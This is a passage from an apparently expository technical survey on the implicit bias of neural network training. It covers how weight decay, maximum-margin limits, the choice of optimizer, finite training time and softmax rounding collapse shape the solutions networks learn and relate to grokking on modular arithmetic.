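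Xie and Li checked the limit on a small transformer trained on text from the Penn Treebank, with $\lambda$ set to 1 and 2. With $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ equal, or set to 0.9 and 0.95, the largest weight settled within the predicted limits of 1 and 0.5. With the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, it exceeded them, although $\beta_1$ was smaller than $\beta_2$ as the theorem requires. Their separate bound for finite runs explains the failure, because it guarantees the limit only if the decay per step is small compared with $1-\beta_2$.

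Gradient noise increases the denominator in Adam's update, so the loss pushes each weight less per step, and Xie and Li consider it unlikely that the weights would reach the limit when the noise is large. If the noise in weight $i$ has a roughly constant size $\sigma_i$ much larger than the average gradient $g_i$, the push from the loss is about $\eta g_i/\sigma_i$. It cancels the decay when $g_i=-\lambda\sigma_iw_i$, which is the condition for an L2 penalty with a separate strength for each weight. By this rough argument, a noisy AdamW run may resemble a penalized problem after all, though the penalties don't appear in the training code.

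### Whether training reaches the penalized optimum

The best argument for the penalized objective is that some training runs explicitly minimize it. If the code adds an L2 penalty to the loss, or uses plain gradient descent with weight decay, a modeller who leaves out the penalty has the wrong objective. The penalty's effects on balance and rank are also useful because they hold even at stationary points that are not global minima.

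Training may still end far from the global minimum, sometimes because of the penalty itself. With three factors, a target of 4 and $\lambda=1$, the best network has three weights of about 1.49. Zero weights are also a local minimum, because near zero the penalty's gradient is larger than the loss's gradient. If all three weights start at the same positive value below about 0.25, gradient descent with small steps takes them to zero. The two-factor network has no such local minimum at this $\lambda$. Training time also limits how much of the penalty's effect appears.

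Normalization layers, which are common in modern networks, are a more basic problem. They rescale the signals that pass through them, so multiplying all the weights just before such a layer by a positive constant doesn't change the network's output. The network can then compute the same function with these weights as small as we like, provided they are not exactly zero. Their representation cost is therefore zero, and penalizing them no longer distinguishes between functions. The objective also has no minimum, since shrinking these weights always lowers it.

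Weight decay still affects such a network, because it changes how fast the network learns. Halving the weights before a normalization layer doubles their gradient. In plain gradient descent, the step is then twice as long and the weights are half the size, so their direction changes about four times as much. Xie and Li describe this as a change in the effective learning rate. Even if decay caused the difference between two runs, a modeller would be wrong to attribute that difference to a preference for small weights.

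Decay can also alter the course of training in networks without this invariance. Under plain gradient descent, the largest curvature of the loss often settles near $2/\eta$. A squared penalty with strength $\gamma/2$ adds $\gamma$ to the curvature in every direction, so one would expect the curvature of the loss itself to settle near $2/\eta-\gamma$. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network on a small set of images with both $\eta$ and $\gamma$ equal to 0.02. The expected value was 99.98, but the curvature levelled off at about 80. This larger drop appeared in fully connected networks only above a certain strength of decay, while in convolutional networks decay mainly damped the oscillations in curvature. Saether and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the pull towards zero also moves the weights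 towards regions of lower curvature, which depends on where the weights are during training.

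## The maximum-margin limit

Cross-entropy has no minimum on separable data because larger weights keep lowering it. The *maximum-margin limit* avoids this problem by comparing networks whose weights have the same overall size. It picks the network that gives the correct answer the largest lead on its worst training example. This optimum depends on how one measures the size of the weights, but not on the strength of a penalty or the number of training steps.

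### The normalized margin

Let $f_y(w,x)$ be the score that a network with weights $w$ gives to answer $y$ on input $x$. The *margin* is the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one, at the training example where that lead is smallest:

$$h(w)=\min_{(x,y)}\Big[f_y(w,x)-\max_{y'\neq y}f_{y'}(w,x)\Big].$$

It is positive when the network gets every training example right.

A network is *homogeneous* of degree $L$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies every output by $c^L$. For a ReLU network without biases, $L$ is the number of layers. Scaling up the weights of such a network can make its margin $h(w)$ as large as we like, so we use the *normalized margin*, $h(w)/\|w\|^L$, which depends only on the direction of the weights. Finding the direction with the largest normalized margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights for which every correct answer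 leads by at least 1.

Biases usually break homogeneity. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling every parameter quadruples the hidden neurons' contribution to the output but only doubles the output bias. The normalized margin then changes with the scale of the weights.

### Letting the penalty vanish

One way to reach the maximum margin is to start with the penalized objective and let $\lambda$ go to zero. Suppose the two-weight classifier from before is trained on $(1,0)$, labeled yes, and $(0,-2)$, labeled no. The correct answers then lead by $w_1$ and $2w_2$. If we measure the size of the weights by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, the normalized margin is largest when the two leads are equal. The weights then point along $(2,1)$, and the normalized margin is $2/\sqrt5$, or about 0.894.

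The weights that minimize the average cross-entropy plus $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ approach this direction slowly:

| $\lambda$ | Best weights | $w_1/w_2$ | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.12, 0.20) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | (2.29, 1.68) | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| $10^{-4}$ | (6.03, 3.62) | 1.67 | 0.86 |
| $10^{-8}$ | (14.4, 7.83) | 1.83 | 0.88 |

With a strong penalty, the second input gets the larger weight because that input is longer, so the same weight produces a larger lead. With a weak penalty, the leads are large and most of the loss comes from the example with the smaller lead, so evening out the leads reduces the loss.

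The same reasoning applies to any homogeneous network. To bring the loss down to a small value $\varepsilon$, the worst lead has to be about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A network with normalized margin $\gamma$ needs weights of size

$$\left(\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\gamma}\right)^{1/L}$$

to achieve this, so a larger normalized margin means a smaller penalty for the same loss.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Regularization Matters* that the global minimizers reach the largest normalized margin in the limit, whatever the network's depth or width. The theorem requires a homogeneous network, cross-entropy loss or its two-class version, and some setting of the weights that classifies every training example correctly. Morwani and colleagues state the theorem for a penalty equal to any positive power of any norm, with the margin normalized by the same norm.

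The theorem applies to global minimizers, which training may not find. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent finds one in a reasonable number of steps, but only for two-layer networks of infinite width, under smoothness conditions that ReLU networks don't meet. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between networks that tie for the largest margin.

The maximum margin also depends on the feasible set. A wider network's maximum margin is at least as large as a narrower one's, since its extra neurons can be set to zero. Fixing the hidden weights can reduce the margin. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the label depends on two of the input's $d$ coordinates and the rest are noise. If the hidden weights can be adjusted, a network with only four ReLU neurons can ignore the noise and classify every input with a large margin. A comparable method with fixed random features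 can't concentrate on the two useful coordinates. Wei and colleagues proved that it needs on the order of $d^2$ training examples, compared with $d$ for the best penalized network.

### Letting training continue forever

The other route uses no penalty. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for a linear classifier, gradient descent on the plain loss ends up in the direction of the largest L2 margin. The weights after $t$ steps are

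$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the smallest weight vector for which every correct answer leads by at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ grows so slowly that it becomes negligible. The theorem requires linearly separable data, a smooth loss that falls off exponentially for large leads (as cross-entropy does), and a learning rate below a limit set by the data and the loss. The starting weights can be anything.

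This happens because the gradient comes mostly from the examples with the smallest leads. An example with a lead of 5 contributes almost 150 times as much to the gradient as one of the same length with a lead of 10. Training therefore keeps raising the smallest leads, and the starting weights matter less and less as the weights grow. In the earlier two-weight regression network, by contrast, the starting difference $w_1-w_2$ affected the result permanently because training ended at finite weights.

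Adding a bias changes which margin training maximizes. The theorem still applies if we treat the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. But, as Soudry and colleagues point out, the squared bias then counts towards the size of the weights, which it doesn't in the standard definition of a maximum-margin classifier.

For networks with several layers, the guarantee is weaker. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) assumed a homogeneous network, an exponential-type loss such as cross-entropy, and a training loss that at some point falls low enough that every training example must be classified correctly. They showed that from then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and if the direction of the weights converges, it converges to that of a KKT point of the margin problem. This result covers ReLU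 networks trained by gradient flow, but for gradient descent with finite steps, the theorem requires a sufficiently small learning rate and a smoother activation, such as the square function.

A KKT point can have a much smaller margin than the best network. Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons and no biases, and its training examples are two inputs of length 1, 150 degrees apart, both labelled yes. The best network uses one neuron for each input and has a normalized margin of 0.25. But a neuron that starts out inactive on both inputs has a gradient of zero and never changes. A neuron with a random initial direction has a one in twelve chance of starting this way. Suppose one neuron does, and the other starts out active on both inputs with a positive output weight. Gradient flow then turns the active neuron towards the direction halfway between the inputs, which gives a KKT point with a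 normalized margin of only 0.13. This is consistent with the theorem, since the normalized margin has increased, but it has not reached the maximum.

Morwani and colleagues cite a proof by Chizat and Bach that training does reach the global maximum for certain networks of infinite width. Outside such cases, a modeller who predicts the maximum-margin network for an unpenalized run is assuming more than Lyu and Li proved. Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits, with and without biases, and the normalized margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data. The trend may therefore extend to some networks that aren't homogeneous.

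### Deriving the sine waves

Modular addition is the best example of what the maximum-margin objective can predict. The networks that Morwani and colleagues analysed are homogeneous of degree three, because each neuron multiplies the square of a sum of input weights by an output weight. If $\omega_i$ contains all the weights of neuron $i$, their measure of size is the $L_{2,3}$ norm,

$$\|w\|_{2,3}=\Big(\sum_i\|\omega_i\|^3\Big)^{1/3},$$

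where $\|\omega_i\|$ is the ordinary L2 norm. For an odd prime $p$, a training set of all $p^2$ addition problems and at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, they proved that the largest normalized margin is

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}.$$

In every network that attains the maximum margin, each active neuron's input and output weights are cosine waves with the same frequency and amplitude, and the phases of its two input waves add up to the phase of its output wave. Each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

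For $p=71$, the formula gives about 0.00046. This is small because the weights have a total size of only 1. Multiplying every weight by 28 increases the lead by a factor of almost 22,000, to about 10.

Using a single frequency maximizes a neuron's contribution to the correct answer's lead over the average wrong one. That contribution is a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of the heights of three waves, one for each input number and one for the output. If a frequency receives a share $z$ of the neuron's squared weights, its largest possible term is proportional to $z^{3/2}$. Putting the entire share into one frequency gives a relative total of 1, while dividing it equally between two gives $2\times(1/2)^{3/2}$, or about 0.71.

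The network as a whole must use every frequency to reach the maximum margin. At that margin, the correct answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's by the same amount on every problem. Plotted against the possible answers, the scores form a flat line with a single spike at the correct answer. This shape contains every frequency, and each neuron can supply only one, so the network needs at least one neuron for each frequency.

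The experiments agree closely with the theorem. For $p=71$, where the theorem requires at least 280 neurons, Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons with 40,000 steps of gradient descent and an $L_{2,3}$ penalty of $10^{-4}$. They doubled the learning rate ten times during training because the gradient becomes very small once the network fits the data. The normalized margin approached the predicted maximum. The neurons were almost perfectly single-frequency and were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

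They also trained a network that the theorem doesn't cover, with ReLUs and an ordinary L2 penalty. Its neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies too, but in a typical neuron the strongest frequency had only about 90% of the input weights' power (the sum of the squared wave heights). The prediction of one frequency per neuron is therefore only approximately right for this network.

### Why the norm matters

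Morwani and colleagues chose the $L_{2,3}$ norm partly for mathematical convenience. They explain that a different exponent would have given them less freedom to combine neurons into a network in which the correct answer leads by the same margin on every problem. Because the exponent of three matches the degree of the network, splitting a neuron into eight half-size copies leaves the norm unchanged, whereas it doubles an L2 penalty.

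This difference can change how many frequencies the better network uses. The construction in the proof uses eight equal neurons for each frequency, which together add a multiple of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ to the score of answer $c$. For $p=71$, we can compare the full network of 35 frequencies with one that uses only frequencies 1, 5, 14, 17 and 25, and with the lookup table. These are their normalized margins under the two norms, multiplied by 100,000:

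| Network | $L_{2,3}$ norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 35 frequencies, 280 neurons | 46.1 | 2.8 |
| 5 frequencies, 40 neurons | 30.1 | 4.8 |
| Lookup table, 10,082 neurons | 7.6 | 0.08 |

Both wave networks beat the lookup table under either norm, but which wave network is better depends on the norm. The network spread evenly over all 35 frequencies is optimal under the $L_{2,3}$ norm, but the five-frequency network beats it under the L2 norm. With five frequencies, some wrong answers trail the correct one by more than twice as much as others, and the margin is only the smallest lead. Using all 35 evens out the leads but requires many more neurons, which the L2 norm penalizes. The calculation doesn't show that five is the best number of frequencies for the L2 norm, or that the best network has eight equal neurons per frequency.

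The ReLU experiment doesn't contradict this. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network has degree two, so the L2 norm is neutral for its neurons, as the $L_{2,3}$ norm is for quadratic ones, and an even spread over frequencies is not surprising. One could separate the effect of the norm from that of the activation by training the quadratic network with an L2 penalty and counting its frequencies.

### The transformer's five frequencies

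The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained at $p=113$ relied on five of the 56 frequencies, so it doesn't match the theorem's conclusion that the network uses every frequency. The transformer had 512 neurons, more than the minimum of 448 that the theorem would require, so the number of neurons doesn't explain the difference.

The transformer also violates several of the theorem's other assumptions. Its attention layer passes scores through a softmax, so the network isn't homogeneous and the proofs for both routes to the margin don't apply. It was trained on 30% of the addition problems, but the argument for the spike requires an equal lead on all of them. Training also used ordinary weight decay of fixed strength instead of a vanishing $L_{2,3}$ penalty, and it ran for a limited time.

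The L2 penalty is a plausible reason for the small number of frequencies. The transformer's signals pass through several weight matrices in a row. When an effect is the product of more than two weights, an L2 penalty favours concentrating it in fewer paths. All the neurons also receive their waves through the same input matrix, so adding a frequency requires extra weights both there and in the neurons. This explanation is a conjecture, because the architecture, the data and the penalty all changed at once.

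The "every frequency" result also depends on the task. Morwani and colleagues extended their analysis from modular addition to other groups, such as the permutations of five objects, where irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. For some groups, the maximum-margin network under the $L_{2,3}$ norm uses only some of the nontrivial representations, although each neuron still uses only one.

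### The optimizer determines the norm

Without a penalty, it is the optimizer that determines which norm belongs in the margin. Take the earlier classifier whose correct answers both lead by $2w_1+w_2$. The gradient for $w_1$ is always twice as large as the gradient for $w_2$. *Sign descent* moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. *Coordinate descent* moves only the weight with the largest gradient. The three methods end up in different directions:

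| Method | Movement of $w_1$ and $w_2$ | Final direction | Norm in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Two to one | $(2,1)$ | Square root of the sum of squares |
| Sign descent | Equal | $(1,1)$ | Largest absolute weight |
| Coordinate descent | Only $w_1$ | $(1,0)$ | Sum of absolute weights |

Each direction has the largest margin under its own norm. For the new input $(2,-3)$, the classifier from gradient descent outputs yes and the one from sign descent outputs no, even though both fit the training data perfectly.

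*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) gives the general version for homogeneous networks. Gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent all take the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step size, but each measures step size with a different norm. If the steps are infinitely small, then once the training loss is low enough, each method approaches a KKT point of the margin-maximization problem for its own norm.

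Adam resembles sign descent when the gradient changes slowly, because each step then moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Gronich and Vardi proved that Adam approaches a KKT point for the largest-weight norm, the same norm in which AdamW limits the weights. Their proof requires a smooth homogeneous network and a learning rate that falls faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity. It also assumes that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin, and it leaves out Adam's stability constant, a small number in the denominator that prevents division by zero.

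To test this, they trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits, with a learning rate proportional to $t^{-0.8}$. Gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, while Adam and a version of sign descent with momentum reached the largest margins under the largest-weight norm. The same pattern appeared with ordinary ReLUs, even though those runs seemed to violate an extra condition that the theorem requires for ReLUs.

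The change of norm could also affect the shape of the waves in modular addition. Under the largest-weight norm, keeping some of a neuron's weights small has no benefit. Replacing the neuron's cosine waves with square waves of the same height roughly doubles the correct answer's lead over the average wrong answer. A square wave has only about 81% of its power in its main frequency, so pure single-frequency neurons may not be optimal for Adam or sign descent. However, comparing average leads doesn't determine which whole network has the largest margin.

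### Adam at a constant learning rate

Many training runs use Adam with a constant learning rate, to which the result about the largest-weight norm may not apply. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi studied learning rates proportional to $t^\alpha$ and found a different kind of behaviour when

$$\alpha>\frac1L-\frac12.$$

A constant rate has $\alpha=0$, so it meets this condition when the degree $L$ is greater than two. For a deep linear network, $L$ is the number of layers.

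In this regime, the gradients shrink so fast that late ones barely affect Adam's relative step sizes for different weights. These relative step sizes settle at values that depend on earlier gradients. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a separate, fixed step size for each weight. In the two-weight classifier, fixed step sizes in the ratio $d_1:d_2$ would lead to the direction $(2d_1,d_2)$. (A constant rate would not produce this effect in that classifier, because it has only one layer.) Different starting weights can lead to different step sizes, and so to different final directions on the same data.

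Gronich and Vardi used this to prove that no fixed margin objective in a certain class describes Adam on deep linear networks in this regime. The class contains functions $R(w)$ that don't change too abruptly. Such a function describes Adam if, for every separable dataset and every starting point from which the loss goes to zero and the weights settle into a direction with a positive margin, that direction is a KKT point of minimizing $R(w)$ subject to every correct answer leading by at least 1. For networks with one neuron per layer, only constant functions meet this condition, and they assign every set of weights the same value. For wider networks, constant functions are the only convex functions that meet it, which rules out the square of any norm. The proof doesn't exclude a nonconvex objective for wider networks, and it assumes continuous time and a stability constant of zero.

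They did find an objective for each individual run. In the same regime, Adam approaches a KKT point for a weighted L2 norm in homogeneous networks in general, including ReLU networks. The weighting comes from the run's own gradients. They trained three-layer ReLU networks with a constant learning rate and calculated the weighting from the end of one run. Under that weighting, the run had a larger margin than four others with different seeds.

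Adam's stability constant complicates the prediction for real training. Once the gradients are small enough, the constant dominates the denominator of the update and Adam behaves like gradient descent, which should eventually favour the ordinary L2 margin. In further runs with PyTorch's default value of $10^{-8}$, the L2 margin rose late in training. But when training stopped, the networks whose learning rates had fallen fastest still had the largest margins under the largest-weight norm.

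The weighted norm is of limited use for predicting what a new run will learn, because the weighting differs between seeds and a modeller has to train the network to find it. Under the rule for choosing constraints, a modeller would therefore not hold the weighting fixed when explaining what many runs have in common.

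## The loss reachable in finite training time

A maximum-margin theorem describes the solution training would approach if it never stopped. The finite-time target, which accounts for the number of steps in a real run, can differ greatly from that limit because training often lowers the loss quickly but changes the solution slowly.

### How slowly the margin direction appears

Take the classifier whose correct answers lead by $w_1$ and $2w_2$, so that the maximum-margin direction is $(2,1)$. Start both weights at zero and train on the average cross-entropy by gradient flow. Let $t$ be the training time, which for small steps is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights then satisfy

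$$w_1+e^{w_1}=1+\frac{t}{2},\qquad 2w_2+e^{2w_2}=1+2t.$$

Solving these equations shows how differently the loss and the direction behave:

| $t$ | Loss | $w_1/w_2$ | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | $1.3\times10^{-2}$ | 1.46 | 0.825 |
| $10^4$ | $1.3\times10^{-4}$ | 1.72 | 0.865 |
| $10^6$ | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 1.81 | 0.875 |
| $10^8$ | $1.3\times10^{-8}$ | 1.85 | 0.880 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 | 0.894 |

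The ratio reaches 1.99 only when $t$ is about $10^{120}$. This slow growth can change the output for new inputs near the boundary between yes and no. For the input $(1,-1.9)$, the maximum-margin classifier outputs yes, but the trained classifier outputs no until $t$ is about $5.5\times10^{11}$.

Soudry and colleagues proved that linear classifiers behave this way in general. The loss falls as $1/t$, but for almost every dataset the distance between the direction of the weights and the maximum-margin direction falls only as $1/\log t$, so halving that distance means roughly squaring the training time. According to *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026), the time needed to reduce the discrepancy in direction to $\delta$ grows roughly as $e^{1/\sqrt{\delta}}$. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence helps explain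 why a classifier can keep improving long after it fits every training example.

### How small the loss has to be

In networks with more than one layer, the starting weights can delay the limit even further. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, studied a network whose effective weight on input $k$ is $u_k^2-v_k^2$, where training adjusts $u_k$ and $v_k$ and both start at $\alpha$. If $g_k$ is the total push that the gradient has given to input $k$, in suitable units, the effective weight is

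$$w_k=\alpha^2\left(e^{g_k}-e^{-g_k}\right).$$

While $w_k$ is small compared with $\alpha^2$, it is nearly proportional to the push, as in an ordinary linear classifier. Once $w_k$ is much larger than $\alpha^2$, it grows exponentially with the push, so modest differences in push become large differences in weight. Suppose the first input has had twice the push of the second and its weight has reached 40. The second weight is then about 20 if $\alpha=10$, but only about 0.6 if $\alpha=0.1$.

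The first kind of behaviour leads to the largest margin under the L2 norm. It belongs to the *kernel regime*, in which a network acts like a linear model built around its starting weights. The second leads to the largest margin under the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours sparse solutions. To bring the loss down to $\varepsilon$, the effective weights have to grow roughly in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the outcome depends on how $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ compares with $\alpha^2$. Moroshko and colleagues proved that the network stays in the kernel regime if $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is much smaller than $\alpha^2$. If it is much larger, the network reaches the sparse solution, provided that the examples with the smallest leads stay the same.

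On a dataset of three examples, a network with $\alpha=100$ has to reach a loss of about $10^{-8700}$ before it noticeably leaves the kernel regime. Even with $\alpha=1$, which Moroshko and colleagues regard as a reasonable starting scale, getting close to the sparse limit requires a loss of about $10^{-434}$. If the loss falls as $1/t$, that takes a training time of around $10^{434}$. Smaller starting weights and extra layers both help, although a network with tiny starting weights may take a long time to begin learning. At ordinary settings, the trained networks matched neither limit, so a model that assumed either one would have been wrong. The exact numbers come from tiny linear problems and won't carry over to other networks, but they show that a theorem can be correct about the limit without describing any feasible training run.

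### Fitting first and shrinking later

Weight decay gives training a second, slower timescale. An example from Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, shows how. A linear model with three weights has to learn to add three numbers from the single example $1+1+1=3$. Any weights that add up to 3 fit this example, but only $(1,1,1)$ adds other numbers correctly. Suppose that training follows gradient flow on

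$$\tfrac12(w_1+w_2+w_3-3)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2\right)$$

with $\lambda=0.01$, starting from $(2,-1,-1)$.

As in the earlier two-weight regression network, the training example affects only the sum $s$ of the weights, which gets close to 3 within about two units of time. The differences between the weights respond only to the decay, and they shrink as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Each weight is therefore

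$$w_i(t)=\frac{s(t)}{3}+d_i\,e^{-\lambda t},\qquad d=(2,-1,-1).$$

| $t$ | Weights | Answer to $1+1+4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (2.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 3.1 |
| 100 | (1.73, 0.63, 0.63) | 4.9 |
| 500 | (1.01, 0.99, 0.99) | 6.0 |

Without the penalty, training would end at $(3,0,0)$. At $t=5$ the network is close to that solution, so a modeller who ignores the penalty predicts the weights almost correctly. By $t=500$ the same prediction is badly wrong, although neither $\lambda$ nor the training loss has changed much.

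Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that these two phases occur much more generally when $\lambda$ is small. During any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow almost the same path as they would without the penalty, and this path leads to a set of stationary points. At times of order $1/\lambda$, the weights drift along that set, taking the direction within it that reduces their squared size fastest. The drift leads towards KKT points of the problem of minimizing the size of the weights on that set.

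Musat explains that the loss doesn't interfere with the drift because, close to the set of zero-loss solutions, its gradient is almost perpendicular to the set. The gradient pulls the weights back if they stray from the set, but only weight decay moves them along it. To test this, Musat trained small two-layer networks on modular addition with squared error and compared each update with the direction that shrinks the weights fastest while keeping the loss at zero. The two agreed best as the networks began to generalize.

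The order of the limits matters here, as it did for the starting scale. The three-weight network ends at $(3,0,0)$ if $\lambda$ goes to zero before training time goes to infinity, and at $(1,1,1)$ if the limits are taken in the opposite order. Assuming very small decay therefore doesn't determine the solution unless the modeller also specifies how long training lasts.

The drift takes on the order of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps of gradient descent, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, this is 100,000 steps. This estimate gives only the scale, and the drift may take many times longer to finish. Boursier and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 20-by-20 matrix of rank three from half of its entries, with $\lambda=0.001$. The training loss was close to zero by $t=1$, but the model at first had too many large singular values. All but three later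 decayed, and the model matched the true matrix by about $t=10{,}000$, or ten times $1/\lambda$. In a second experiment with the same $\lambda$, a ReLU network with 100 neurons learned a function of one variable from ten points. It took until about $t=100{,}000$ to reach a simple solution with few kinks.

The theorem requires a smooth loss, so it doesn't strictly cover the ReLU experiment. It also requires the stationary points near the end of the first phase to form a smooth surface of local minima. It excludes classification on separable data, where the first phase would never reach a finite solution.

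### A sharp switch between early and late solutions

Grokking is often abrupt, but the three-weight network improves gradually. Its mean squared error on random inputs halves about every 35 units of time. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) showed how a slow decay can produce a sudden change in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. Their analysis covers classification and regression but requires a smooth homogeneous network with large starting weights.

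If the starting weights have scale $\alpha$, the decay shrinks them roughly as $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$. While they are large, a tiny change in their direction alters the output enough to fit the data, so the network stays in the kernel regime even though its weights are shrinking. They lose this advantage at about

$$t=\frac{\log\alpha}{\lambda},$$

when their scale is down to 1. From then on, the network can fit the data only by changing the direction of its weights substantially.

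Lyu and colleagues proved that the network still computes the kernel solution just before this time, and that just after it the network comes close to a KKT point of the margin problem or, in regression, of the problem of fitting the data with the smallest weights. The gap on either side can be any fixed fraction of the waiting time, however small, as long as $\alpha$ is large enough and $\lambda$ shrinks as a power of $\alpha$. The theorem guarantees only that the network gets close to the late solution at some moment in the window just after the waiting time. As Boursier and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover what happens after that.

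Whether the early or the late solution generalizes better depends on the data. In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained the network with effective weights $u_k^2-v_k^2$ on 256 examples with 100,000 inputs each, only three of which affected the answer. The early solution has the largest L2 margin and spreads its weight over many inputs, so it failed on new examples. The late solution is sparse and classified them all correctly. They then used their theory to construct a dataset on which the early solution should generalize and the late one shouldn't. The network first reached 100% test accuracy and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call *misgrokking*. This is strong evidence for their account, because if smaller weights alone explained better generalization, test accuracy should have improved later in training.

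The formula for the switching time was less exact. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with $\alpha=10$, a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda=10^{-4}$. The formula gives about 230,000 steps. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. An error of a factor of four is not surprising for a result about very large $\alpha$, but a modeller who used the formula to predict the solution at 500,000 steps would have wrongly predicted the late one.

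### Grokking as slow norm reduction, and its rivals

On this account, grokking happens because a network first finds a solution that fits only the training examples, and weight decay then slowly moves it to one with smaller weights that also works on the other examples. For modular addition, the later solution is the sine-wave one. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.002 and $\lambda=10^{-4}$, so $1/(\eta\lambda)$ was five million steps. The network fitted the training problems within a million steps and generalized after about ten million. Larger starting weights or weaker decay delayed the change, as the theory predicts. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained, weight decay shrank each weight by about 0.1% per step, so $1/(\eta\lambda)$ was about 1,000 steps, and the transformer generalized after around 10,000.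 That is at least the right order of magnitude, though neither theorem covers the transformer's optimizer.

Lyu and colleagues list several other explanations. Training might move randomly among solutions that fit the data, go through repeated instabilities, or build useful representations slowly. Slow representation learning is compatible with slow norm reduction, since it may just describe what changes inside the network while the weights shrink.

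Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, offer a more serious rival explanation. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower the cross-entropy by scaling up its scores, which doesn't change any answer. They found that the gradient then points largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. On their account, generalization is late because training mostly scales up the scores, and weight decay helps because it counteracts the scaling. They tested this with an optimizer that removes the part of the gradient parallel to the weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113, without weight decay, reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps and had no initial period of memorization.

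Prieto and colleagues also produced grokking without weight decay while the weights grew substantially, so grokking doesn't always require shrinking weights. Norm reduction could still explain grokking in runs that use decay, since their runs had none. The result is also consistent with the margin theorems, because the normalized margin can rise while the weights grow. Lyu and colleagues found that their network also eventually generalized without decay, but gradually instead of suddenly.

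Boursier and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay, but Prieto and colleagues cite several studies that observed it in shallow networks trained with squared error and no regularization. Prieto and colleagues found no generalization in the same settings with more than one hidden layer. The two-phase theorem allows grokking without weight decay because it puts no limit on how long the first phase lasts. If that phase has a fast part and a slow part, generalization can come late.

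### When rounding error stops training

Rounding can also stop training while the exact gradient is still nonzero. In single precision (32 bits per number), adding anything smaller than about $6\times10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. The softmax function adds up one exponential for each answer, so if the correct answer's score is far enough ahead, adding the other exponentials doesn't change the computed sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*.

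Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated how large the correct answer's lead over all the wrong answers combined must be for this to happen. The threshold is 16.6 in single precision, 36.7 in double precision (64 bits), and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. In the two-weight classifier, both leads pass 16.6 by about $t=32$ million, when $w_1/w_2$ is still about 1.85. A run that stopped learning there would never get much closer to the maximum-margin direction.

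Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay and with training sets of different sizes. When they trained on 40% of the problems, collapse began before the network had generalized at all. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise and then stopped rising when collapse began, which happened earlier in single precision than in double. When they set the correct answer's gradient to zero, generalization stopped in a very similar way. These results are good evidence that rounding was the cause.

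Their main remedy was to replace the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. This prevented collapse and led to grokking, but it also changed the loss, so the network may have generalized partly because it had a different objective. Barron and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting the code to compute ordinary cross-entropy more accurately. They trained two-layer networks without weight decay to compute $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97. With the standard code, test accuracy had reached 61% when the leads hit the threshold, and it then fell to 23%. With the corrected code, it went on to reach 85%.

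The fall occurs because collapse leaves the gradients of the wrong answers intact. When almost no gradient is left, the running average in Adam's denominator shrinks. When a few examples drop back below the threshold, their gradients return and Adam divides them by a very small number, producing a huge step. Some researchers have proposed these repeated instabilities as the cause of grokking. But in Barron and colleagues' runs on addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the corrected code eliminated the jumps, and the networks generalized sooner with all five seeds.

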